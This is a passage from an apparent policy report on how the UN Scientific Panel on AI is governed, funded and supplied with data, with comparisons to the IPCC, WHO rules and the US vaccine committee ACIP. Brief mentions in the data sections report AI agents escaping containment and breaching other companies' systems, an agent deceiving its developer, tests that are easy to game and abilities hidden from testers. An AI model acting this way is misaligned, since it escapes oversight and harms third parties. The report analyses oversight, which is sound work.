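A state that disliked a sentence could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the sentence would take two thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 votes. By contrast, the IPCC's consensus rule lets a single determined government hold up a line. The council would also try to approve the whole report by consensus, with a two-thirds vote as the fallback. Fourteen states voting together could therefore stop a change they disliked, but they could also withhold approval from the entire report. A bloc of that size could plausibly form, because many governments want to attract the same few companies.

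Morse and colleagues cite the councils that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have 36 and 35 member states, as evidence that such an arrangement can work in technical fields. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those councils mostly approve standards, which are whatever the members agree on. Whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen doesn't depend on how 27 governments vote, and a finding they had amended would be less credible, even if it was right.

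### What governments agreed

The General Assembly instead created a single group of 40 experts with no council of states or plenary, so no government approves the outline or text of its reports. AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, lists the other main terms in *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). Members are unpaid, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

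This came out of negotiations in which, according to Oweke, the developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and more influence over who was nominated. He says the richer countries "fervently" opposed any channel for government influence. He represented one side, which may have influenced his choice of word, but both positions make sense. A government with few AI scientists of its own gains most from a formal seat, while the United States, Britain and France can expect their researchers to be on any expert panel whatever the rules are.

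Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies. They also wanted to protect it from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations. Governments limited the UN to administrative and logistical help. According to Oweke, they preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies rather than hand the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. However, that office coordinates the secretariat in practice.

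More importantly, the negotiators did not give the UN Panel a plenary. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides the rules on conflicts of interest, choosing experts and approving reports. Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel, so they passed a vague resolution that does not explain how it is to get its rules. The Panel's members therefore have to write many of their own rules.

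The result is close to what Pouget and colleagues had warned against, a report that scientists write alone under the UN's name. Their warning about how such a report would treat the risks of advanced AI has not come true so far. The Panel's preliminary report gave those risks a prominent place, which some critics thought too prominent. Their warning about political support looked more accurate when the General Assembly appointed the members.

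### The vote on the members

In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote in the UN General Assembly on the 40 members of the AI Panel. Earlier in the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed two people to another UN oversight body without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's members, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member countries did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia were among those in favour, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic.

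The American representative called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the organisation should return to its core work on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She was objecting to the Panel's existence, so probably no choice of members would have satisfied her.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Russia's nominee. Its representative said that the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against this nominee without voting against the other 39.

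Britain voted in favour, and its representative urged the Panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China asked the Panel to treat help for less advanced countries as a core issue.

The vote is also an argument against the IPCC's model. If a plenary had to approve the Panel's summary by consensus, a government that did not want the Panel to exist could object to every line. The United States has no such power over the summary. It can still ignore the Panel, which is a real loss because most of the leading developers are American and Washington has more power over them than any other government.

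### Members who work for technology companies

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. They include Joëlle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to humanitarian work, health and sustainability. When António Guterres presented the list, he promised that all the members would act independently of any government, company or institution, according to *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* by the Slovak news agency SITA.

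Oweke doubts that the promise is enough. Companies pay for much of AI research, which tilts it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society, and some have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable findings. An employee who serves in a personal capacity still has a manager, and may hesitate over a sentence that would embarrass the company even without being told to.

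Morse and colleagues write that people in the industry have unparalleled information on what AI can do and how it can go wrong, which is the case for including them. Someone who has trained a frontier model can tell the other members things that an academic might take a year to discover, such as that a published test is easy to game or that a safeguard a company advertises rarely holds up once people use the model.

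This argument supports drawing on insiders' knowledge, but it does not settle where insiders should sit. Confidentiality agreements usually stop employees from sharing the most important facts, such as unpublished test results, so a panel that appoints a company's engineer gets the engineer's judgement but not the company's data. It can get much of the same judgement from former employees. Morse and colleagues' ban on current employees applies only to the committee that writes the main report. They would allow up to three people with industry ties in each of four working groups of 15 to 20 members, so such people could make up as much as a fifth of a group, twice their share on the UN Panel.

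They would also set up a council for developers, large and small, and for companies that use AI. It would meet the experts at least three times a year and see their draft, and could add a footnote to the report if its members were unanimous. A similar council would represent civil society. This arrangement would let readers see which opinions came from companies. The ozone panels' experience suggests that people are more useful when they share the work than when they comment on it afterwards, but ozone engineers were answering narrower questions.

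The UN also has a forum for technology executives, the AI for Good Global Commission, which is separate from the Panel. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff of Salesforce and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members. Keeping the executives in a separate body protects the Panel's text from their influence. But people may confuse the two, because the UN and its telecommunications agency called the commission's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, planned for the same week that the Panel presented its report there.

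### Who pays for the Panel

The UN Panel gets its money from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose own money comes from the technology industry. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had named its donors without saying how much each had given, in what form or on what conditions. They added that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so at least one of the critics wanted it to succeed.

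In September, Ahmed (2026) made a more pointed accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times. Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models it assesses, and that the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

A tie of this kind does not show that a donor influenced what the Panel wrote, and the Panel has published work that is unflattering to developers. Its preliminary report warned that safeguards were falling behind, and its first brief was about an incident during an OpenAI evaluation. But money can also affect which subjects a body studies, and that is much harder to detect. Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in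 use, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the Panel never explained how it chose its priorities, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose them deliberately or out of habit.

They propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect one government's money with one report. They also want the Panel's scientific work clearly separated from the UN office that runs its secretariat, since that office has its own policy goals. Pooling would also help if a donor left, which would put a body with four donors in trouble. AEI doubted from the start that the money was secure.

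The Panel's members are unpaid, so the UN cannot threaten their income, but someone else has to support them while they work on the report. A company or a rich university can easily spare a researcher for a few weeks. AEI points out that experts from poorer countries, who often have fewer resources in their existing jobs, may find it harder to take part, and these are the people developing countries most wanted on the Panel.

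### Rules on conflicts of interest

Other expert bodies have had decades to decide how to handle members' interests, and they have chosen different approaches. Tucker and colleagues compare the European Medicines Agency, WHO and the IPCC. The table adds the ozone treaty's technology panel and the two AI panels.

| Body | What happens to a member's interests | Who can see the declaration |
|---|---|---|
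| European Medicines Agency | Each expert files a declaration. Current employees of drug companies cannot take part. | Anyone, in a searchable database |
| WHO | Experts declare interests before a meeting or report, and WHO decides whether they may take part. | WHO discloses relevant interests to the other participants or to readers |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews each declaration. | The committee, in confidence |
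| Ozone technology panel | Members from industry may serve. They update their declarations every year and step aside where necessary. | Anyone |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Members must be independent of companies that provide AI systems. | Anyone |
| UN Panel on AI | Members serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions. | By July 2026, the Panel had published no individual declarations |

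The European Medicines Agency can exclude company employees because Europe has thousands of doctors and pharmacologists who don't work for drug companies. Few people outside the industry know how to redesign a refrigerator, so the ozone panel has to include company employees and relies on openness instead. AI is somewhere in between. Many capable researchers work at universities, but most people who have trained a frontier model work for a developer or used to, and some professors consult for developers or own shares in them.

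The UN Panel allows industry members, as the ozone panel does, but discloses even less to the public than the IPCC's rules provide for, since readers of an IPCC report at least know that a committee has looked at the disclosure forms. Including company employees seems to call for more disclosure, because readers need to know exactly what each of them earns, owns and is working on.

Tucker and colleagues recommend full individual declarations of interests and a standing committee that can require a member to withdraw from a discussion. Barral, for example, might contribute to a chapter on AI in medicine but leave the room when the others discuss an evaluation of a Google model. Neither measure would require a new resolution or much money. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, again objected to the Panel's "structural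 opacity".

Declarations of interest reveal a scientist's salary or shareholdings but not their opinions. Under the IPCC's policy, a scientist who sincerely holds a strong view and gains nothing from it does not have a conflict of interest. Expert bodies therefore have to deal with such views by balancing their membership.

### When a government dismisses its advisers

The most thorough recent attack on an expert body's independence was by the US government on its own vaccine advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). ACIP has guided American vaccine policy since 1964. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does not have to follow the committee's recommendations, but when it accepts one, most private health plans have to cover the vaccine at no cost to patients. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines poorer children get free.

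Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing opponent of vaccines, became US health secretary in 2025. He had promised senators that he would leave the vaccine advisory committee (ACIP) alone, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. On 9 June 2025 his department removed all 17 of its members.

The department gave two reasons for the dismissals (HHS, 2025). Kennedy said the committee had been a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", presenting the dismissals as a defence of independence. The department also complained that the previous administration had appointed 13 of the members in 2024, which would have kept Kennedy from choosing a majority until 2028. The second reason is more revealing, because the department was objecting to terms that outlast a government, which exist to stop a new minister from replacing all the advisers.

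Kennedy's new members voted to weaken several recommendations, including the one that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. Kevin Ault, a former member of the committee, told CIDRAP that the new members had focused on a single study that supported Kennedy's view and disregarded dozens of others. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11 without waiting for the committee to vote. When medical associations sued, the government's lawyers argued that the committee was a "purely advisory entity" and that Kennedy could act without it, according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026).

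The associations initially won. American law requires the government to keep its advisory committees balanced, and on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had not done so. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. He blocked 13 of the appointments, suspended the new committee's votes and stopped the cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule.

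Glasspool Malone and Malone reasonably reply in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that Kennedy was not the first to clear out a committee. In 2021 the Biden administration removed the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency, and a court rejected a challenge from some of the dismissed members. Robert Malone has an obvious stake in the argument as one of the blocked members, but the precedent matters because each replacement makes the next one easier to defend. On Murphy's reading, Kennedy's case differs in the qualifications of the people he chose.

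The court victory did not restore the committee. In June 2026 Kennedy's department rewrote the committee's charter, narrowing its role in recommending vaccines and giving it more to do on other ways of preventing disease. A department spokeswoman told CIDRAP that the change clarified the committee's role and kept its mission. The paediatricians' lawyer called it an attempt to make things look better on paper.

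The government appealed, but only against the ruling on the 13 appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said the committee could not meet because Kennedy feared Judge Murphy would block any new members as well. The committee had cancelled two meetings between the ruling and the hearing. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that some of the appeal judges also had doubts about Murphy's order, and that the chief judge could not find where it explained why blocking the appointees was justified.

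In November the committee still had no working membership, and the health department was taking nominations until the end of the year. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), published by a medical society that is one of the plaintiffs, lists decisions that nobody was making, such as whether to offer an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Medical societies had published their own advice, but they can't require insurers to pay for anything. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this advice a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to do the committee's job.

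The effect on patients depends on how each coverage rule is written. In August 2026 regulators approved Moderna's new influenza vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, get it free because Congress wrote coverage of influenza vaccines into law. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that people between 50 and 64 may have to pay, since their insurers only have to cover what the committee recommends. The committee's older recommendations are still in force, so ordinary influenza vaccines remain free.

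### How exposed the AI bodies are

The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members by vote, so no health secretary could dismiss them alone. A government that dislikes them would have to persuade many others. The Panel also has little power for anyone to seize. ACIP was worth capturing because its votes affected spending, which the Panel's reports do not. If governments ever tied rules to the Panel's findings, for example by restricting any model it judged dangerous, companies and ministers would have a much stronger reason to fight over its membership.

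National bodies are easier to interfere with. One government can change the priorities, staff and leadership of an AI safety institute, and the European Commission alone selects the EU's scientific panel. American law gave the paediatricians a way to challenge Kennedy's choices, and their lawsuit has stopped the cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule, though it has not produced a committee that can meet. Having more than one source of advice also helps. If the UN Panel lost its funding or its members became afraid to speak out, the International AI Safety Report could still be published. That is a better reason to keep both than any division of subjects between them, though the safeguard is weaker because the same person chairs one and co-chairs the other.

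The UN Panel has one weakness that ACIP lacked. All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a different Secretary-General will draw up the next list and could replace everyone at once without dismissing anybody. Staggered terms, with about a third of the seats opening each year, would prevent this. But they would also leave each new Secretary-General with experts chosen by a predecessor, which is what Kennedy complained about in 2025.

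## What data does such a body need, and who holds them?

Experts free of political and commercial pressure can still mislead governments if they never see the important evidence. Neither the UN Panel nor the International AI Safety Report can make anyone hand over data, so both depend on what others choose to publish.

### Six kinds of data

Test results are the most obvious need. Developers hold most of them, and AI safety institutes and a few outside testing firms hold the rest. The public sees a selection, usually in the document that a developer publishes with a new model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that rigorous testing by independent third parties, like that for drugs and aircraft, is missing. Experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe complained that developers have no standard template for reporting results, which makes it hard to compare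 two companies' figures. Some of the secrecy is scientifically justified, since test writers keep their questions private to stop models from memorising the answers.

An incident may leave traces in the developer's logs, at the company that was using the model, and in police or hospital records. The UN Panel points to public databases at the OECD and MIT, but these depend heavily on press reports, which seldom cover near misses. If a developer stops an agent just before it deletes a customer's files, probably only the developer's staff will know. Jackson and colleagues add that a published entry often shows that something happened, but not which tools the AI system used or how far a person was responsible.

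Developers can also see how people use the models they host, and some publish summaries. The UN Panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and that no provider publishes a comparable total of users across all the big chatbots. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer cannot see how they use it.

Outsiders can count some kinds of misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Cyberattacks that use AI are harder to count, because the public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues also warn that once attackers use AI routinely, researchers will lose their baseline for what attackers can do without it.

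Data on computing power show who could train a frontier model. Chip makers, cloud companies and developers know where the chips are, and everyone else relies on estimates. The UN Panel cites an estimate that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. This leaves out any cluster that its owner has hidden. At several steps of the supply chain, such as the design of AI chips and the manufacture of the most advanced ones, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, so an expert body that could see the sales records of a handful of firms would know most of what it needed. The Panel itself complains about environmental data, because nobody measures AI's use of energy and water in a standard way.

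Data on models that companies use only internally are the hardest to get. A developer may work with a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, and outsiders learn about it from leaks or what the company later chooses to publish. Developers set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to release, and the UN Panel notes that nobody outside verifies them. It also says developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. If they are right, the models that most influence that progress could be ones no outsider has tested.

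Data on how AI affects people are the most scattered. Employers, schools, hospitals and national statistical offices each hold some. A developer's logs can show that a teenager talked to a chatbot every night, but not whether her marks fell. The UN Panel says that the economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistics and developers give statisticians more access. Most of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking places. Much of it also comes from snapshots, such as case studies, rather than from following the same people for years.

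### Telling WHO within 24 hours

Governments solved a similar problem for disease outbreaks with the International Health Regulations. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text.

A health ministry that hears of unexplained deaths in a town works through a chart with four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the ministry must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. After notifying, the ministry must keep sending WHO the information it has, including laboratory results, the number of cases and deaths, and the measures it is taking. If it knows too little to answer the questions,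 it should consult WHO anyway. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations changed the wording of this provision from "may" to "should".

WHO can pick up a report from a source other than the ministry, such as a newspaper or a foreign laboratory, and ask the government to verify it. The government then has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. Other countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find a case that has crossed a border. A government that hides an outbreak therefore risks having its neighbours report it. If it refuses WHO's help in assessing a serious risk, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

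In exchange, governments get some confidentiality. WHO confidentially sends other countries the information they need. It normally holds back what a government has reported until the event becomes an international emergency, the disease is shown to have spread abroad, or control measures look likely to fail. WHO can release information to the public only if other information about the event is already public.

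The International Health Regulations include no fine for late notification, and a government that reports an outbreak honestly may see its neighbours close their borders. The main pressure on a reluctant government is therefore WHO's right to use other sources. A health ministry usually learns of an outbreak from its own doctors and laboratories, but an AI developer is often the first to know that its model has done something dangerous. A treaty that required states to notify an international body about AI incidents would therefore achieve little unless each state also required its developers to notify the state.

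### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

WHO learns of outbreaks through notification, but making a vaccine also requires samples of the virus. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird influenza for most of the year, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. The virologist Malik Peiris explains in *One world, one health* that Indonesia did so because a company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus and the country could not afford the vaccine.

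WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011 after four years of negotiation. Countries are supposed to quickly share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with GISRS, the laboratory network that also prepares the seasonal vaccine advice. The framework puts access to vaccines "on an equal footing" with this sharing. It uses two standard contracts, one for laboratories in the network and one for any outside company or university that wants a virus. The second contract also requires manufacturers to give WHO something in return.

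Vaccine makers typically have to donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it, or reserve that much at an affordable price, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. Universities don't have to contribute, but WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* reports that 29 of the 76 research institutions with agreements offered a contribution, mostly training. Companies also pay WHO, which spends the money on laboratories and preparedness. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts, $350 million in contributions, support for 86 countries, and a claim on about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

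No influenza pandemic has tested these promises since 2011, and manufacturers may find them hard to keep when their own governments want every dose. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether WHO has had as much bargaining power as the negotiators expected. The contracts also cover only physical samples, while genetic sequences are handled separately, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains. A company that can work from a published sequence may never need to request the virus or sign a contract.

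### The unfinished annex

WHO's members wanted a similar exchange for other pathogens, but they left it to an annex when they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They still disagree over the annex, and according to PAHO, the Agreement cannot open for signature until it is finished.

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators made progress on access and benefits and will meet again in January, February and March. They did not finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2026, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they still intend to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027.

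WHO member states disagree mainly about what users must promise before seeing pathogen data. Developing countries united behind binding contracts with manufacturers at the September round (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Rich countries want researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). That would be convenient for scientists, but nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence and owed something for it.

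Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks both sides are arguing over the wrong point. He argues that withholding a pathogen gives a country little leverage, because a company can often get it elsewhere, and that tracking who used which sequence may be impractical. Restrictions also slow scientists trying to develop a vaccine. He would impose obligations on manufacturers when they ask for permission to sell a product, since governments control that step and do not need to prove where the company got its data.

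This argument works well for vaccines, and it also applies to some data on AI. A developer that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European reporting rules, even if it would not have volunteered the information. Regulators lose this leverage over models that companies keep for themselves instead of selling, which is one reason information about those models is so hard to get.

### What AI developers have to report

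The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duty applies to developers whether or not they sign. Under a separate rule, makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will report to national authorities. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so their makers are likely to file few reports before then.

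California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk. They must also report a theft of model weights or a loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. If an agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the incident would fall outside these provisions, though it could still be reportable if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In Europe, the code would cover the same break-in if it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach.

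SB 53 also covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks of such use, normally every three months. These are the companies' own judgments, but they are more than most governments receive. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The other two channels are a voluntary questionnaire and an automated incident monitor. In the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023, developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Their reports describe procedures, so a reader can learn that a company has an incident team but not which incidents the team has handled. The OECD also runs the incident monitor, which uses software to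 collect press articles, group those about the same event and write a summary.

| Channel | What it covers | Who receives it | How fast | Can an international expert body see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | It has no right to. The EU's own scientific panel can ask the Commission for information. |
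| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; internal use normally every three months | Only an anonymised annual summary of incidents, which the state must produce from January 2027 |
| OECD incident monitor | Whatever the press reports | Anyone | No deadline | Yes |
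| Hiroshima Process reports | Developers' descriptions of how they manage risks | The OECD, which publishes them | No deadline for incidents | Yes |

The UN Panel can therefore read the information in the two public channels, which is the least detailed. The detailed reports go to officials in Brussels and Sacramento, who have to protect trade secrets. Neither law entitles the Panel to see those reports.

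### Why holders keep data back

Developers have commercial reasons to keep test results secret, because a full set can reveal to competitors what a company is working on and how well it is going. Publishing results can also be dangerous. The UN Panel describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two packets of data. Publishing that result before programmers fixed the flaw would have helped attackers exploit it.

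Liability is probably the strongest reason for developers not to record incidents of harm. Families have sued companies over suicides that they blame on chatbots. A developer that records a similar case and shares it with an international panel may expect that record to be used against it in court.

Phone companies and internet firms had some of the same worries about sharing data during the pandemic, when epidemiologists wanted to know how people were moving around. *Non-traditional data in pandemic preparedness and response* (Mazzoli, Varela-Lasheras and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 modellers, mostly in Europe. Only 10% said they could use all the data they needed. Reluctance to share affected 30% of the datasets from new sources such as phones and social media, and 15% of traditional health datasets. The survey is small, but the gap is about what one would expect between data collected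 for public health and data collected for business.

Within a few months, 17 mobile operators in 22 EU countries and Norway gave the European Commission access to phone data. Researchers needed to know how many people had travelled between two regions, which a company can report without identifying any customer. An AI developer could likewise report how many times its safeguards had blocked a request for help with a cyberattack, without sharing the conversations.

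Goodwill of this kind tends to fade, and Mazzoli and colleagues write that such data have been getting harder to obtain since the pandemic. Spain is an exception. Its transport ministry still publishes detailed figures on people's movements under an arrangement with the mobile operator Orange and a data firm. A standing body for AI would do well to make such arrangements before it needs the data.

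A reporting scheme in American aviation addresses the fear of liability. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots. An expert panel on AI would have no power to punish developers either, but it also could not promise them leniency, which only governments can do.

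The influenza framework suggests that holders share data more readily when they get something in return. Developers would probably value prompt warnings about attacks on competitors that might also work on them. A government with little AI industry could offer developers test questions they lack, written in its own languages, and ask for access to the results. Money might also help, but it would look odd for a body to pay developers for data about their own products, and the companies hardly need it.

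### Agreeing on what to count

Sharing data is of limited use if each holder counts different things. For example, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, an entry in the OECD monitor, describes AI agents that got out of a closed environment and gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems. Under the OECD's definitions, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly do so. The monitor's software labelled this event a hazard because it found "no indication of realized harm", although its own summary mentions breaches at two named companies. A human reviewer or the companies themselves might have labelled it an incident.

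The same event could count as a serious incident in the EU, fall below the threshold in California and be classed as a hazard by the OECD. Jackson and colleagues also found that different sources can give very different estimates of the damage from one event.

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common form for incident reports with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The compulsory part is more promising because legislators in Europe and California could adopt it without rewriting their laws to match each other, which they are unlikely to do. They could ask developers to fill in the same few fields, such as the date, the model and version, what it did, who was harmed and how anyone found out. A field for near misses would add events that the legal definitions mostly leave out.

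Even in health, definitions can delay an agreement for a long time. In September 2026, the negotiators of the pandemic annex were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and had not settled which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A body for AI could start collecting reports before settling its definitions, provided it keeps the original descriptions so that old cases can be reclassified.

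### National or central collection

Someone also has to decide who assesses the data first. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University compares how the UN monitors other dangers. For famine, UN experts assess vulnerable countries themselves, which makes the results comparable but takes a lot of money and staff. For epidemics, aviation and nuclear safety, governments do the first assessment and UN agencies combine the results. Governments know their own laws and conditions, but some will report late or badly, or apply the method differently.

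Fournier-Tombs expected the UN Panel to begin with a global assessment and later add national ones from governments or an observatory such as the OECD's. She also wanted the Panel to measure risks with a method it could repeat each year, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a policy had worked.

The best arrangement probably differs between kinds of data. Data on computing power are best collected centrally, because a few companies have most of the records. National statistical offices are better placed to collect data on effects on people, because an office in Nairobi can ask Kenyan workers questions that nobody in Geneva would think of. Incident reports are harder to assign. The duty to report is a matter of national or European law, so the reports will go to those authorities first. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a purely national system would leave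 the rest of the world dependent on what those two governments chose to share.

African governments have proposed a compromise for pathogens that might also suit AI incident reports. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*, samples and data would stay under the control of countries or regional hubs. Manufacturers would sign one agreement with the hub for access and another with WHO on sharing the benefits. Similarly, regulators and safety institutes could keep the full AI incident reports, send a short record in a common format to a central register, and let a few members of the expert body read the originals under a confidentiality agreement. The holders would give up less, and the experts would at least know which reports to request.

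## How can the body check data it did not produce?

In 2021 WHO set up a standing group of 27 experts on the origins of new diseases and asked them to work out where COVID-19 had come from. The Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO, unrelated to either of the groups called SAGE) met 52 times, according to WHO (2025). When it reported in June 2025, it had not been able to determine the origin of COVID-19.

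WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) reports that the members had no original raw data from any source. WHO had asked China for 508 genetic sequences from patients in January and February 2020, more details of the animals on sale at markets in Wuhan, and staff health records, audits and biosafety documents from the city's laboratories. China shared none of this. Representatives of the Wuhan Institute of Virology gave verbal assurances that the institute followed the correct procedures, but the international team that visited in 2021 carried out no physical inspections. WHO also did not get the data behind other governments' reports on a possible laboratory leak.

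The experts could still judge some explanations. The virus's genome is public, so they could compare it with natural coronaviruses, and they found no evidence that favoured deliberate engineering. They also concluded that most of the published evidence points to spread from animals. But they could neither rule out nor confirm a laboratory accident, because the relevant evidence would be in files they had never seen, and adding more virologists would not have changed that. In early 2026, 23 of the 27 original members repeated the main finding in Nature's *COVID's origins*.

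An expert body on AI has the same problem with developers.

### Five levels of checking

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot break into a company's network without human help. An expert body could check this claim in five ways, each stronger and usually more expensive than the one before.

The body could simply accept the developer's statement. This shows what the company is willing to say in public, which is stronger evidence where a reporting law penalises false statements, but it does not establish that the claim is true. SAGO had the same kind of evidence about safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

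The body could ask how the developer tested the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says testers should write down what they want a test to measure and why they chose it. They should also record each change to the test and its effect on the result. With a similar record from the developer, an expert could see that the developer judged hacking ability with a multiple-choice quiz or gave up after three attempts, but not whether the staff did what they wrote down or which tests they left out.

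Outsiders could run the test again, so the body would not have to trust the developer's own result. In one example from SAGO's evidence, Italian researchers had reported traces of the COVID-19 virus in sewage from December 2019, before the world knew about the outbreak, but an independent laboratory in the Netherlands could not verify the result.

What a repeat test of an AI model can establish depends on how much access the testers have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, testers can only question the model and read its output. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With white-box access, they can examine everything and retrain the model to see what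 it could do. Testers with only black-box access are more likely to miss an ability that the model has but does not readily show.

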